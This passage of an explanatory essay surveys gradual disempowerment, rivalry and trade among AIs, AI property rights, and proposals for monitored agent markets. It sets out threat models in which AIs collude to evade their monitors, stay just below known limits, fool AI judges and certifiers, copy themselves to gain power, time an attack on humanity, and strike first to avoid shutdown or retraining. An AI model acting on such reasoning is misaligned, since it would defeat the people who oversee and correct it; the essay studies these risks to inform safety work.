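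A treaty could remove the pressure if every country agreed to spend a minimum on its people and to reserve certain decisions for them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such rules would hold for long, because the more burdensome a rule is, the more people gain by getting round it. If some countries refused to sign, the world's strongest economies might end up being those where people had the least power. A treaty would also probably protect people's welfare better than their influence, because outsiders can see whether a population is well fed but can't easily see whether a minister is making decisions or just signing what an AI has written.

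Defence matters because the growth-minded country wins only if its size allows it to conquer or coerce the other. If a small country can deter an attack, as countries with nuclear weapons can today, its people may continue to live well even if it falls to a tenth of its rival's size. Critch's essay also describes how deterrence could fail. In a scenario called "Flash War", two countries deter each other with systems that detect an attack and retaliate automatically. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In another version, humans make the final decision, but they have orders to retaliate and the system has given them false information.

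A defence against foreign countries also does nothing to limit competition between companies at home. In the fastest version of the production web, three AI-run organisations are covering the Earth with factories. To avoid conflict, they divide the planet and each fortifies its own sector, which protects them from one another but doesn't stop humans from dying out.

### Criticisms and replies

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Gradual Disempowerment* thought power was more likely to pass to a small group of humans, or to plainly misaligned AIs, than to slip away from everyone. A co-author replied that most AIs will serve companies, governments and other organisations rather than individuals. These organisations serve people less well than they seem to, and they could hold power for longer than people do. Someone outside the ruling group would have about as little influence under a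 small group of humans as if all humans had lost power, but would have a better chance of surviving, because human rulers also need air and water.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow problem leaves time to respond. It says that leaving the work until later may make sense, because we will understand the problem much better once it has started and powerful AI could help us deal with it. It also warns that refusing to hand control to an aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Postponing the work is reasonable if a sudden AI takeover is the more urgent danger. But people would have less influence by then than they have now, and the cost of protecting them is highest early in the transition.

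Honest AI advice might not be enough either. The same *Gradual Disempowerment* author imagined asking a wise AI whether humanity had a problem. The AI confirms that it does and recommends a massive reform of the government, but declines to help further because destabilising the government would be illegal.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption, common to several accounts of gradual disempowerment, that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could cause enough unrest to interrupt it. Whether the delay helped would depend on how people used it, since the pressure to automate would return when progress resumed.

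Even sympathetic readers have found few solutions. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls all the known options horrible, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. They suggest restricting what AIs may own, taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect restrictions on AI to be mostly stopgaps. Delegates are more promising because they could negotiate at machine speed, so keeping people involved would cause less delay. But delegates would have to represent people faithfully, which depends on the alignment research that Christiano recommended.

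### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Some recent experiments suggest that faithful AIs could still harm people they don't serve. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated an assistant that helped one party while a bystander shared the same space. The bystander lost power in between 27% and 96% of the generated settings, depending on the conditions. The share was highest when the assistant worked out its user's goal and pursued it, and lowest when it tried to maximise its user's power to act. Making the assistant more capable did not always make things worse for the bystander. These were simple artificial worlds, so the percentages are a poor guide to real economies, but the results weaken the hope that giving each owner a faithful AI would be enough to protect everyone else.

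*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how people use language models in practice. It treats reliance on AI as disempowering only when it distorts people's view of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own. The study describes how this could contribute to the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear. If teams of humans and AIs produce work that departs from human values but costs less than work by humans alone, competition will spread it through the economy. Although a person who relies too much on a chatbot can stop using it, a society that has handed over its institutions may not be able to take them back.

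Companies have also taken early steps towards something like the production web. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe organisations whose AI agents increasingly deal with those of customers and suppliers. They warn that failures can arise between agents where no single organisation's controls apply. But they say that agents do worst at tasks where mistakes take a long time to show, such as long-term planning. Running a company involves a lot of such planning, so the automated chief executives in Critch's story would need abilities that today's agents lack.

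None of this measures whether people are losing influence over society as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how much of the most widely consumed culture it produces. They also suggest measuring the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the laws. In their illustrative model, wages collapse only late, so measures like these might give an earlier warning than pay or employment would.

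## Using rivalry and trade among AIs to protect humans

The companies in Critch's production web leave humans with nothing, but no single one could have taken over the world, because the others would have stopped it. Some writers think humans could take advantage of this. If AIs restrained one another, or gained more from trading with people than from robbing them, humans might be safe even among AIs that didn't care about them.

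### AIs that hold one another to account

David Brin, a scientist and science fiction writer, wants to control AIs the way free societies control powerful people, by letting rivals check them. He calls this *reciprocal accountability*, and in a podcast interview for the engineering company Jacobs (2023) he discussed how it might be the key to safe AI. Courts use a similar principle when jurors who can't match a clever lawyer listen to another clever lawyer who is paid to find flaws in the first one's case.

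Brin's WIRED article *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* argues that AIs need separate identities to be held accountable. An AI with a lasting identity has a reputation to lose, and others can refuse to deal with it if it cheats. An anonymous program could cheat and come back under another name. An AI need not be conscious to have a "soul" in this sense, and Brin expects AIs to feign personhood convincingly long before any of them are conscious.

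Brin prefers rivalry among AIs to a general pause because he doubts that a pause would hold. At Asilomar, California, in 1975, biologists did agree to pause genetic engineering. In Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, Brin says that pause worked because the important players were few, known, transparent and mature, and that none of this is true of AI. Rivalry, unlike a pause, doesn't need everyone's agreement. In *The Future Is Not Determined by AI's Capabilities*, Brin (2026) calls people who expect cold machine minds to crush us "glowering doomers".

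The number of AIs matters most when some are trustworthy and some are not. If all of them cared about people, one would probably be as good as many, and if none did, humans would be in trouble either way. In a mixed world, a single AI might turn out to be untrustworthy, whereas many AIs would almost certainly include some that sided with humans. Humans might also decide the outcome of a conflict between two AIs of similar strength, even if they could not have resisted either alone.

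In *The Polarity Problem*, a 2023 draft, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with many superintelligences to one with a single dominant AI. They suppose that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing our values. A single dominant AI would then be safe about 10% of the time, while in a large population about 10% of the AIs would be our advocates. They compare humans to small states that gain influence by joining coalitions. But small states usually bring something to a coalition, such as ports, votes or soldiers, and humans would need to bring something too.

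### Five AIs and two conditions

Whether 10% is enough depends on how many trustworthy AIs it takes to protect us. In this invented example, five equally powerful AIs are each trustworthy with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.1. The table gives the probability that humans are safe.

| What safety requires | Each trustworthy with probability 0.7 | Each trustworthy with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
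| At least one trustworthy AI | 0.998 | 0.41 |
| A trustworthy majority | 0.84 | 0.009 |
| All five trustworthy | 0.17 | 0.00001 |
| Any of these, if all five share the same flaw or none has it | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The first three rows assume that the AIs fail independently. If each AI has a 0.7 probability of being trustworthy, a group that needs only a trustworthy majority is safer than a single AI, and its probability of being safe rises to 0.95 with 15 AIs. But if one bad AI can cause a catastrophe, for instance by releasing a plague that the others can't stop, five AIs are much more dangerous than one, and with 15 the probability of safety falls below 0.005.

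In the last row the AIs all go wrong together, so five are only as safe as one. Correlated failure is a serious possibility because developers copy one another's methods and train on much of the same text, so AIs from five different companies could share the same hidden fault.

Rivalry protects humans only if the AIs fail fairly independently and defence is at least as strong as attack. Variety among AIs is good if defence is strong, but it makes disaster more likely if one bad AI is enough to cause it. In that case, humans would be better off with five copies of the same model (a 0.70 chance of avoiding disaster) than with five independent ones (0.17). Anyone who recommends variety therefore has to know something about weapons and computer security as well as AI.

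The 0.1 column, where each AI has a 10% chance of being friendly, is a problem for Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment. If humans need only one powerful friend, having several AIs instead of one raises their chances from 10% to 41%. If they need most of the AIs to be friendly, it lowers their chances to less than 1%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's conclusion seems right if a friendly minority can protect us, but showing that it can is the largest part of the argument.

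### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model whether several AIs would survive one another in the first place. They assume that the first powerful AI attacks its nearest rival as soon as it can, and that the rival prepares a defence as soon as it can. Let $A$ be the time needed to prepare the attack, $D$ the time needed to prepare the defence, and $L$ the time by which the rival lags behind. One AI ends up alone at the top if

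$$A < L + D$$

Suppose the leading AI needs 30 days to prepare an attack and a rival needs 10 days to prepare a defence. A rival 15 days behind the leader finishes its defence on day 25 and survives. A rival 25 days behind finishes on day 35, which is too late, even though defence takes a third as long as attack. In one of the paper's examples, the lag is months while attack and defence take days, and the probability of a single winner is at least 92%.

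The model leaves out bargaining, so it probably overstates the chance of a single winner. But it shows that having several AI developers isn't enough unless they are closely matched. A close race also gives each developer a reason to skimp on safety, which makes it less likely that any of their AIs is trustworthy.

Better defences would help without making the race closer. Security engineers already build some software so that an intruder who breaks one part gains little access to the rest. The seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, lets each component reach only the memory and functions it has explicit permission to use, and engineers have proved mathematically that this isolation holds. Systems built on seL4 withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the American military's research agency. There is no comparable defence against a new biological virus.

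### When AIs might collude

AIs that are supposed to watch one another may decide to cooperate against us instead, as Hendrycks feared his AI Leviathan might. Economists have a standard way to work out when silence pays. Suppose an AI gains 1 unit a month by ignoring another's misconduct, and each month the arrangement has a probability $\delta$ of surviving to the next. Silence is then worth

$$1+\delta+\delta^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

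If humans pay 10 units for a report, the AI should stay silent only when $\delta$ is above 0.9. Humans can therefore discourage collusion by paying more for reports, or by inspecting often enough to make any arrangement short-lived. Competition also discourages collusion, because an AI that exposes a rival takes the rival's customers.

This works for ordinary misconduct, but a plot to take over the world is different, because no reward that humans could offer would match a large share of everything they own. The conspirators' main problem would be trusting one another. An agreement to divide the world has no court to enforce it, and any of them might strike first once humans were out of the way. AIs might solve this better than people can, since two programs that can read each other's code could check in advance whether the other will keep a promise. (That is much easier with a short program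 than with a large neural network, whose behaviour is hard to predict from its weights.)

Similar AIs would also find it easier to collude. If each member of a plot independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, a plot among five AIs stays secret 59% of the time and one among 20 only 12% of the time. But if the 20 are copies of a single model and all make the same choice, the plot stays secret 90% of the time. The copies may not need to communicate, because each can expect the others to reason as it does. Having AIs of unrelated design check one another would be safer but would cost more.

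### When AIs might fight

AIs that didn't collude might fight each other, and humans could be hurt even if none of the AIs were attacking them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity could become a "civilian casualty", and say their preference for many AIs depends on persistent conflict being rare.

Conflict would be hard to avoid if each AI wanted to use the whole world for its own purpose. An AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only pencils have nothing to gain from coexisting forever. Even successive versions of the same program could be enemies if an update changed their goals, and the older version would have a reason to act before it was replaced.

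A simple model shows how this could affect the timing of an attack on humans. Let $p(t)$ be an AI's chance of defeating humanity if it attacks after $t$ years, and $n(t)$ the number of equally strong AIs that would then fight over what was left. Its chance of final victory is

$$\frac{p(t)}{n(t)}$$

Suppose $p$ starts at 1% and doubles every year, while $n$ starts at 1 and grows by half every year. The AI does best to wait about six and a half years, until it is sure of beating humanity, and then has roughly a 7% chance of beating everyone else. If $p$ instead grows by half every year and $n$ doubles, waiting only lowers the AI's chance of success, so its best option is to attack at once, with a 1% chance.

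Rivalry could push weak AIs into attacking too early and failing, which would give humans warnings that a patient AI with no rivals would never give. Some failed attacks might still kill a great many people, and an AI might stage one to frighten governments into banning its future competitors. But if one AI seemed about to win, all the others would have a reason to help humans stop it.

All this assumes AIs that always want more. An AI that wanted less could settle for a share, as countries and companies usually do. It would be more willing to settle if it could be sure of keeping its share, and Salib and Goldstein want the law to provide that assurance.

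### Why each side might strike first

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, co-author of *The Polarity Problem*, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They want this to protect humans, whether or not AIs are conscious, and point out that companies already have these rights.

They are concerned with AIs of roughly human ability that have goals of their own. Under present law, such an AI is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40%, the owner will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI, knowing this, has a reason to act first. "Attack" here has a broad meaning and includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. Salib and Goldstein use these payoffs, in which higher numbers are better:

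| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side acts sensibly but both end up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would each get if both held back.

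Threatening to punish the AIs doesn't help, because they already expect to be shut down. A right not to be deleted might help a little, but it is fragile. It could produce a truce in which AIs obey for a payoff of 1,500 while humans exploit them for a payoff of 3,500. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the truce would be impossible. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AIs, leaving themselves at most 2,999, when they could have 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone. The AIs would also suspect humans of planning to withdraw the right later, because humans give something up by granting it.

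### How contracts change the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary contracts between humans and AIs. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce, so neither side gains by breaking it. A contract not to attack would be unenforceable, because nobody would be left to sue after a successful attack.

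AIs would also need property rights, because otherwise anyone could confiscate what they had earned. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners who had lent money to these merchants couldn't recover it, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchants.

In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than the 5,000 it would get from a surprise attack, and each further trade adds to the difference.

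That calculation treats a trade in the distant future as worth as much as one today. If an AI discounts each successive trade steeply enough, even an endless series won't be worth more than attacking, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean that more trades were needed. If each trade is worth a fraction $d$ less than the one before, an endless series is worth $3/d$, which exceeds 5,000 only if $d$ is below 0.06%. An AI that saw a one-in-three chance each year of losing everything would do better to attack if it made one trade a day, but much better to keep trading if it made a hundred. The argument therefore works only if there is a great deal of trade and the AIs are fairly confident about their future.

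Even when trade is worth more than attack, each side should attack if it expects the other to. If continued trade is worth 10,000, an AI should choose peace if it thinks humans are more than about 17% likely to do the same. If trade is worth only 5,001, the AI has to be more than 99.9% sure. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights before AIs become dangerous, as a sacrifice that shows they mean it.

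The model also fixes the value of an attack at 5,000. But trade makes both sides richer, which leaves more to steal, and stealing it becomes easier if AIs grow stronger. For trade to keep deterring attacks, the gains from future trade have to grow at least as fast as the gains from attacking.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the countries that fought the First World War had traded heavily with one another, and Salib and Goldstein mention that war as a possible case of a country fighting because it feared a rival's growing power. Humans would have more reason for that fear, since AIs could gain on them much faster than one country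 gains on another.

Peace wouldn't necessarily preserve human influence either. Salib and Goldstein consider a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so neither should accept less in a settlement. If the AIs' chance of winning were 95%, they could expect 76% and humans only 4%. Humans might then rationally accept a peace that left them with little more than 4% of the resources.

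### What humans would have to sell

For trade to protect humans in the long run, humans must have something that AIs want. They could sell land and other resources, but only once, so Salib and Goldstein base their argument on human labour. They appeal to *comparative advantage*, which means being able to do a task while giving up less than others would, because they don't expect people to stay better than AIs at any valuable task forever.

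In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She can do her own taxes in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Doing the work herself would cost Alice $500 in lost earnings, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty. An AI might likewise pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the job better, because it has more valuable uses for its computing time.

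Comparative advantage ensures that such a trade produces a gain, but not that Betty can live on her share. Cheap copies would lower her wage, as with Hanson's contract lawyer. If Alice were an AI that could run another copy of herself for $2 an hour, the copy would do the taxes for $1, so Betty would earn at most $8 in an eight-hour day.

Betty's wage stays high only if something prevents Alice from making cheap copies. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a shortage of AI chips could do this. If every chip can already do $1,000 worth of work an hour, using one for Alice's taxes costs $500 in lost work, whatever the electricity costs. People don't need AI chips to live, so AIs could pay them well in things that the AIs produce cheaply.

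A shortage of energy would have the opposite effect. Suppose an AI can repair a server using 1 unit of energy, while a person needs 10 units for food and heating while doing the same repair. The AI won't give the person more than 1 unit for the work, which leaves them 9 units short. Salib and Goldstein admit that such an AI would have a strong incentive to take all the power for itself and let people starve. They hope that very capable AIs would remove the shortage, perhaps by making nuclear fusion work. That is possible, but an AI that found an abundant source of energy might use it to run more chips until energy was scarce again.

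In the comments on a forum post also called *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Seth Herd objected that AIs would not remain scarce for long, because factories could produce new workers as they produce goods. Each task would get its own specialised AI, he argued, leaving humans only the jobs where customers insisted on a human. Salib replied that there were no guarantees, but that profitable trade could last much longer than most people assume. He compared humans to South Korea, which became rich by trading with America while remaining poorer per person. He suggested that people could be immensely wealthy by today's standards even if AIs owned nearly everything. However, AIs could copy themselves, so humans would face a kind of competition that South Koreans did not.

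### AIs that copy themselves

Copying also threatens the balance of power that both proposals need. Herd pointed out that even human sociopaths mostly obey the law, because they need other people's cooperation. An AI that wants more helpers can copy itself instead. Suppose 100 AIs of equal strength hold one another in check, and one of them secretly acquires enough computers to run 150 copies of itself. It now controls 151 of the 250 AIs, more than all its rivals put together.

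Salib and Goldstein answer that the rights they propose don't include a right to reproduce. They would also deny AIs a right to improve themselves and any general right to privacy, and might require AIs to record how they use computing power and give regulators copies of their weights. An AI that owned property would have something to lose by breaking these rules. Penalties would have to depend on how much an offence helped the AI gain uncontrollable power, since it might do no immediate harm. Humans could also prepare a way, even an unreliable one, of shutting down rogue AIs, or of crippling the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, since losing those chips would hurt AIs much more than people.

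An AI might also hesitate to copy itself, because a copy needs computing power, competes for the same customers, and could become a rival as its experiences diverge. This hesitation offers some protection against careless copying, but little against an AI whose goals stay the same in every copy. Salib and Goldstein themselves note that millions of copies with identical goals, if they could coordinate, would be best described as a single decision-maker. A world that seemed to have many competing AIs could then be close to having only one.

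Herd suggested giving rights to the first AIs but not to unlimited copies of them, and perhaps capping the wealth any AI could own. This is close to what Salib and Goldstein want, and it has the same difficulty, because an AI that copied itself illegally in a country with looser rules might gain more than any court could take away.

His other objection was that an unaligned AI would respect human property only until it could safely take it, so rights might just give it time to prepare. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen and would make the eventual conflict worse, but they reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so in the worst case rights only delay the war. That follows from their payoffs, but those payoffs assume that humans have already built an AI they can't reliably control. If humans could still control it, or decide not to build it, letting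 AIs accumulate property could create a danger humans might otherwise have avoided.

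## Google DeepMind's proposals for regulated agent markets

Brin, like Salib and Goldstein, hopes that AIs will behave well because it is in their interest. Researchers at Google DeepMind also want to rely on incentives, but they don't expect the right ones to appear on their own. They argue that people could make an AI ecosystem safe by designing the markets in which agents compete, including the rules on who may trade and when trading must stop.

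### Accidental and planned economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies agent economies by their origin and their *permeability*. People may plan an agent economy, or it may emerge by accident as companies adopt agents. Permeability is how easily events inside the agent economy affect the human economy, and the reverse. A laboratory that let agents trade play money would have a planned economy that was almost sealed. In a fully permeable economy, agents would simply be taking part in the ordinary economy. Tomašev and colleagues think we are heading for a vast and highly permeable agent economy that nobody planned.

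High permeability is dangerous because agents trade faster than people can react. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. If agents used a separate currency that people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision, a sell-off among agents would take longer to affect people's savings.

Tomašev and colleagues don't want to seal off the agent economy completely, because that would make it useless. No single company can decide how permeable it should be. A bank that isolates its own agents gains little if its customers and suppliers connect theirs to everything.

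### Equal budgets and shared missions

More capable AI agents will probably negotiate better deals for their users. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence of this, and the advantage could add up if agents negotiate constantly. To counter it, they propose an auction, based on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which each user's agent gets the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources such as computing time and data.

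Suppose Alice and Bob each get 100 credits to bid for 10 hours of computing time and 10 datasets. Alice's agent spends 80 credits on computing and 20 on data, and Bob's does the reverse. Each hour and each dataset then costs 10 credits, so Alice gets eight hours and two datasets, and Bob gets two hours and eight datasets. Each could have bought what the other has, so neither should envy the other, which is Dworkin's test of fairness.

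Bob could easily cheat in the auction if he were able to create fake identities. With nine of them, he would control 1,000 of the 1,100 credits. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human, for instance by scanning irises. They also concede that equal budgets would not guarantee equal results, because a more capable agent might bid more cleverly or get more out of the same computing time.

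If people received new credits regularly, they would keep some purchasing power even after AI had taken their jobs. This could slow the loss of influence that Millidge expects. But the credits buy computing power, and the companies that own data centres have no obvious reason to put theirs into a common pool.

Markets could also pay agents for progress on goals that people had agreed on, such as reducing plastic pollution. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *mission economy*. They acknowledge that critics of similar human schemes complain that governments pick winners and that one mission can harm another. Agents might also learn to collect the reward without making progress, much as Avida's organisms evolved to beat Ofria's test.

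### General intelligence as a network

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply the same approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform any task humans routinely perform. They think AGI may first appear as a *patchwork*, a network of agents that are generally intelligent together but not individually. Most safety research assumes instead that one developer will build AGI as a single system, which the developer can test before release.

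Their argument is partly economic. The most advanced models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers meet the demand with many specialized agents. Shared protocols then let these agents find and hire one another. For a financial report, one agent might search for news, another extract figures from company filings, a third run the calculations, and a fourth assign the work and write the summary.

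Such a network might become generally intelligent without anyone noticing. Each developer would have tested only its own agent, and the network's abilities might increase suddenly when somebody introduced a better way of assigning tasks. Humans might also be part of the network, doing physical or specialised jobs while the agents set the goals.

Whether this happens before a single system reaches AGI depends on how fast individual models improve. *Distributional AGI Safety* cites their patchy skills and trouble with long tasks, but Reid and colleagues report that models' ability to complete long software tasks has been rising rapidly since late 2024. Dividing work among specialists also lets errors accumulate. If five agents each do their part correctly 95% of the time and nobody checks, the final result is right only 77% of the time. Even if a single AGI came first, others would follow,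 and their interactions would need rules too.

### Four layers of protection

Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one safeguard to be enough, so they propose four layers.

The *market's design* should make harmful behaviour expensive. Suppose agents share a database and one of them fills it with near-duplicates, which makes searching slower and less accurate for the others. The market could charge higher fees for entries that contain less new information, so an entry that was 95% redundant would cost a lot to add.

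The second layer is *baseline safety* for each agent. For example, an authorised overseer must be able to stop it. This is harder if the agent has handed parts of its task to other agents, because the overseer has to find and stop them too.

*Monitoring* is meant to catch what the rules miss. Software would map which agents work together and look for any group becoming unusually tightly connected and capable, which might be the core of a patchwork AGI. Agents could learn to stay just below any limit they know about, so the overseers would keep some criteria secret and change them.

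*Regulation* adds the authority of human institutions. Insurers could charge more for riskier agents and refuse to cover agents without adequate controls. If a market required insurance, agents that were refused cover could not take part.

If each layer stopped 90% of dangerous actions and the layers failed independently, one dangerous action in 10,000 would get through. But several layers depend on AI overseers, and if those overseers shared a model, they could fail together and remove most of that protection.

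### One transaction

In a market that combined these proposals, an investment firm's agent might need figures from 2,000 company filings and hire a small software company's document-reading agent for £400.

A cryptographic key identifies the reading agent in a central directory and links it to the software company. Any agents it creates are linked to the company too, so there is always a person or company to hold responsible. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, would let AIs own property and be sued themselves.

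The agent's registered role determines its permissions. It can open the database of filings, but it can't run code or move money. If it needs another agent to run code, the request has to pass through a monitored gateway.

To show its reputation, the agent presents statements about its earlier jobs, digitally signed by a marketplace. The buyer can check that nobody has altered them, but they are only as trustworthy as the marketplace. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) points out that an agent with high ratings on easy tasks may fail on hard ones, and proposes basing permissions on tests designed to make agents fail. The buyer's agent can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it can afford £400 without revealing how much more it could pay.

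A *smart contract*, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, handles the payment. An ordinary program can't tell whether the figures are good enough, so an AI judge decides. If the judge rejects the work, the contract withholds the money and alerts the overseers. For a riskier job, the agent would also have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an overseer found it had been malicious or negligent. The judge is a weak point, because an agent that can fool it could be paid for bad work.

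Suppose the reading agent has mistaken losses for profits, and thousands of other agents start trading on its figures. A *circuit breaker* detects the unusual activity and automatically slows it by raising fees or limiting the busiest agents, then halts all non-essential trading if necessary. If the number of bad trades doubled every second, it would grow a billionfold in the 30 seconds a person might take to understand the first alert. Human experts would therefore handle only the cases automated systems could not settle.

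A tamper-proof log then lets investigators trace the losses back to the misread filings. They still have to decide who should pay: the software company, the developer of the model it used, or perhaps the investment firm for failing to check. When many agents have contributed to the harm, Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating the group as a single legal entity, as the law does with a company and its employees. But unlike a company, a group of agents that came together for one afternoon may have no assets, so its victims would depend on bonds, insurance and the agents' owners for compensation.

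### Whether the rules shape selection

Safety checks cost money and time, so safe agents may lose business to unsafe ones. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this and hope that buyers will pay more for certified agents. With invented figures, the profits per job might be:

| Agent | Running cost | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and certified | £10 | £13 | £3 |
| Unsafe and uncertified | £8 | £10 | £2 |
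| Unsafe but certified by mistake | £8 | £13 | £5 |

Certification makes safe agents more profitable, so owners would run more copies of them. But it makes fooling the certifier even more profitable. If an agent caught cheating only loses its earnings, cheating is the better strategy unless the certifier catches at least 40% of cheats. If the agent also forfeits a £20 bond, catching 8% is enough. Bonds can therefore make up for fairly poor detection. However, a large bond would exclude honest firms that couldn't afford it, and no bond would deter an AI that expected to take over the market.

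Premiums, fees and bonds can shape selection because they change which agents do best. Circuit breakers and limits on computing power mostly slow it down. If unsafe agents earn more than safe ones, halving the speed of trade will only double the time they take to become the majority. The delay helps if people use it to improve the certifier. Boudry and Friederich would call shaping selection in this way domestication, and it would work only as well as the certifier's tests.

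### Trading outside the market

These proposals only work if agents can't do business outside the regulated markets. *Virtual Agent Economies* discusses making it illegal to trade with unregistered agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) explains why a voluntary register would not be enough. Agents could present false credentials, and many buyers would rather not check them, because checking costs money and might lose them business. Agents can also harm people who had no chance to choose a registered one, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car.

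A country with looser rules could attract agents that had failed certification elsewhere. How much the country gained would depend on where the agents' customers lived. In the example above, suppose 70 of the 100 customers live in countries that require certification. A certified agent that serves all 70 earns £210. An unsafe agent can serve only the other 30 and earns £60. The certified agent can't profitably compete for those 30, because its running cost equals the £10 price they pay. If fewer than 40 customers lived in countries that require certification, the unsafe agent would earn more than the certified one.

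So a large group of countries could probably make safety profitable without every country's agreement. Tomašev and colleagues want international standards that leave misaligned agents no safe haven, but for ordinary trade, controlling access to most customers may be enough. Controlling access wouldn't work when the buyer is an army, or when uncertified agents trade mainly with one another, as the companies in Critch's production web do.

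### Who runs the market

Somebody has to maintain the directory, appoint the judges and decide when to halt trading. Tomašev and colleagues admit that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI, could capture these controls and disable them or turn them against others. Whoever could freeze any agent's assets would come close to being a singleton inside the market. An operator that also sold agents, as Google does, would have a reason to favour its own.

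*AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for a constitution for agent economies, illustrates how hard the problem is. Five human adjudicators would decide every change to the constitution by majority vote, so three people could rewrite the rules for a very large economy. The proposal includes ways to select and replace the adjudicators, but it acknowledges as a limitation that it doesn't settle who governs them. It also warns that flawless records could make a market look respectable even if its agents were doing something harmful.

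Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. The DeepMind proposals best fit the second situation. Their success depends on persuading people to move business into such a market from the open internet, where agents can trade without the cost of these safeguards.

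### What exists in 2026

The communication systems are the most advanced part. Agents can already use outside tools through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, deal with one another through Google's Agent2Agent protocol, and make payments through another protocol. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites cryptographically, so that a site can check where they came from. Much of the technology that helps agents trade has arrived before the means of policing them.

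Governments have made some progress on identifying agents and keeping records. Singapore's framework for AI agents recommends tracking each one and establishing who is accountable for it. The United States began an initiative on agent standards in 2026, and China's internet regulator called for a central registration platform where people could look up an agent's developer and abilities. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. However, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's register records only that a system exists and who provides it. The paper proposes a register that would also link each agent to a legal person and to the documents defining what the agent may do.

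Liability rules are even less developed. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents by April, and the EU's AI Act doesn't specify who is responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions. No technical standard covered the whole process of people delegating authority to agents and agents delegating it further.

Nobody appears to have built a market with all four layers. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) develops the DeepMind framework into a more detailed design, in which agents need certification to enter and are stopped immediately if they take an unauthorised action. But detailed designs are not evidence that the safeguards work. *AgentCity*, for example, describes all its safety and performance figures as hypotheses. Tomašev and colleagues recommend small trials, such as letting agents manage a university's electricity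 or a district's water. These could reveal crashes and loopholes, but they probably wouldn't show how well the rules would constrain agents much more capable than their overseers.

The 2026 Singapore consensus on AI safety research agrees that much remains unsolved. Tools for identifying agents are improving, but those for detecting and correcting harmful behaviour are less mature, and most monitoring still takes place inside individual systems. Some popular agents already ignore websites' published instructions to automated visitors. Agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together, but commercial secrecy makes it hard for rival companies to test their agents against one another. The paper also expresses doubt that institutions will adapt quickly enough. It adds that researchers had known for years how to prevent some kinds of recent AI incidents, but market incentives alone had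 not been enough to make companies do so.

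## Experiments and incidents with populations of AI agents

Researchers have also put groups of language-model agents into simulated worlds where resources run short or interests conflict. In a real incident in July 2026, hundreds of agents cooperated on something their developer had never asked for.

### Five agents and a lake

Hammond and colleagues cite the GovSim test to show how badly models share resources. In this test, from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five agents shared a lake that could hold 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents chose their catches privately, learned what the others had taken, and talked. The remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tons. If the stock fell below 5 tons, it never recovered.

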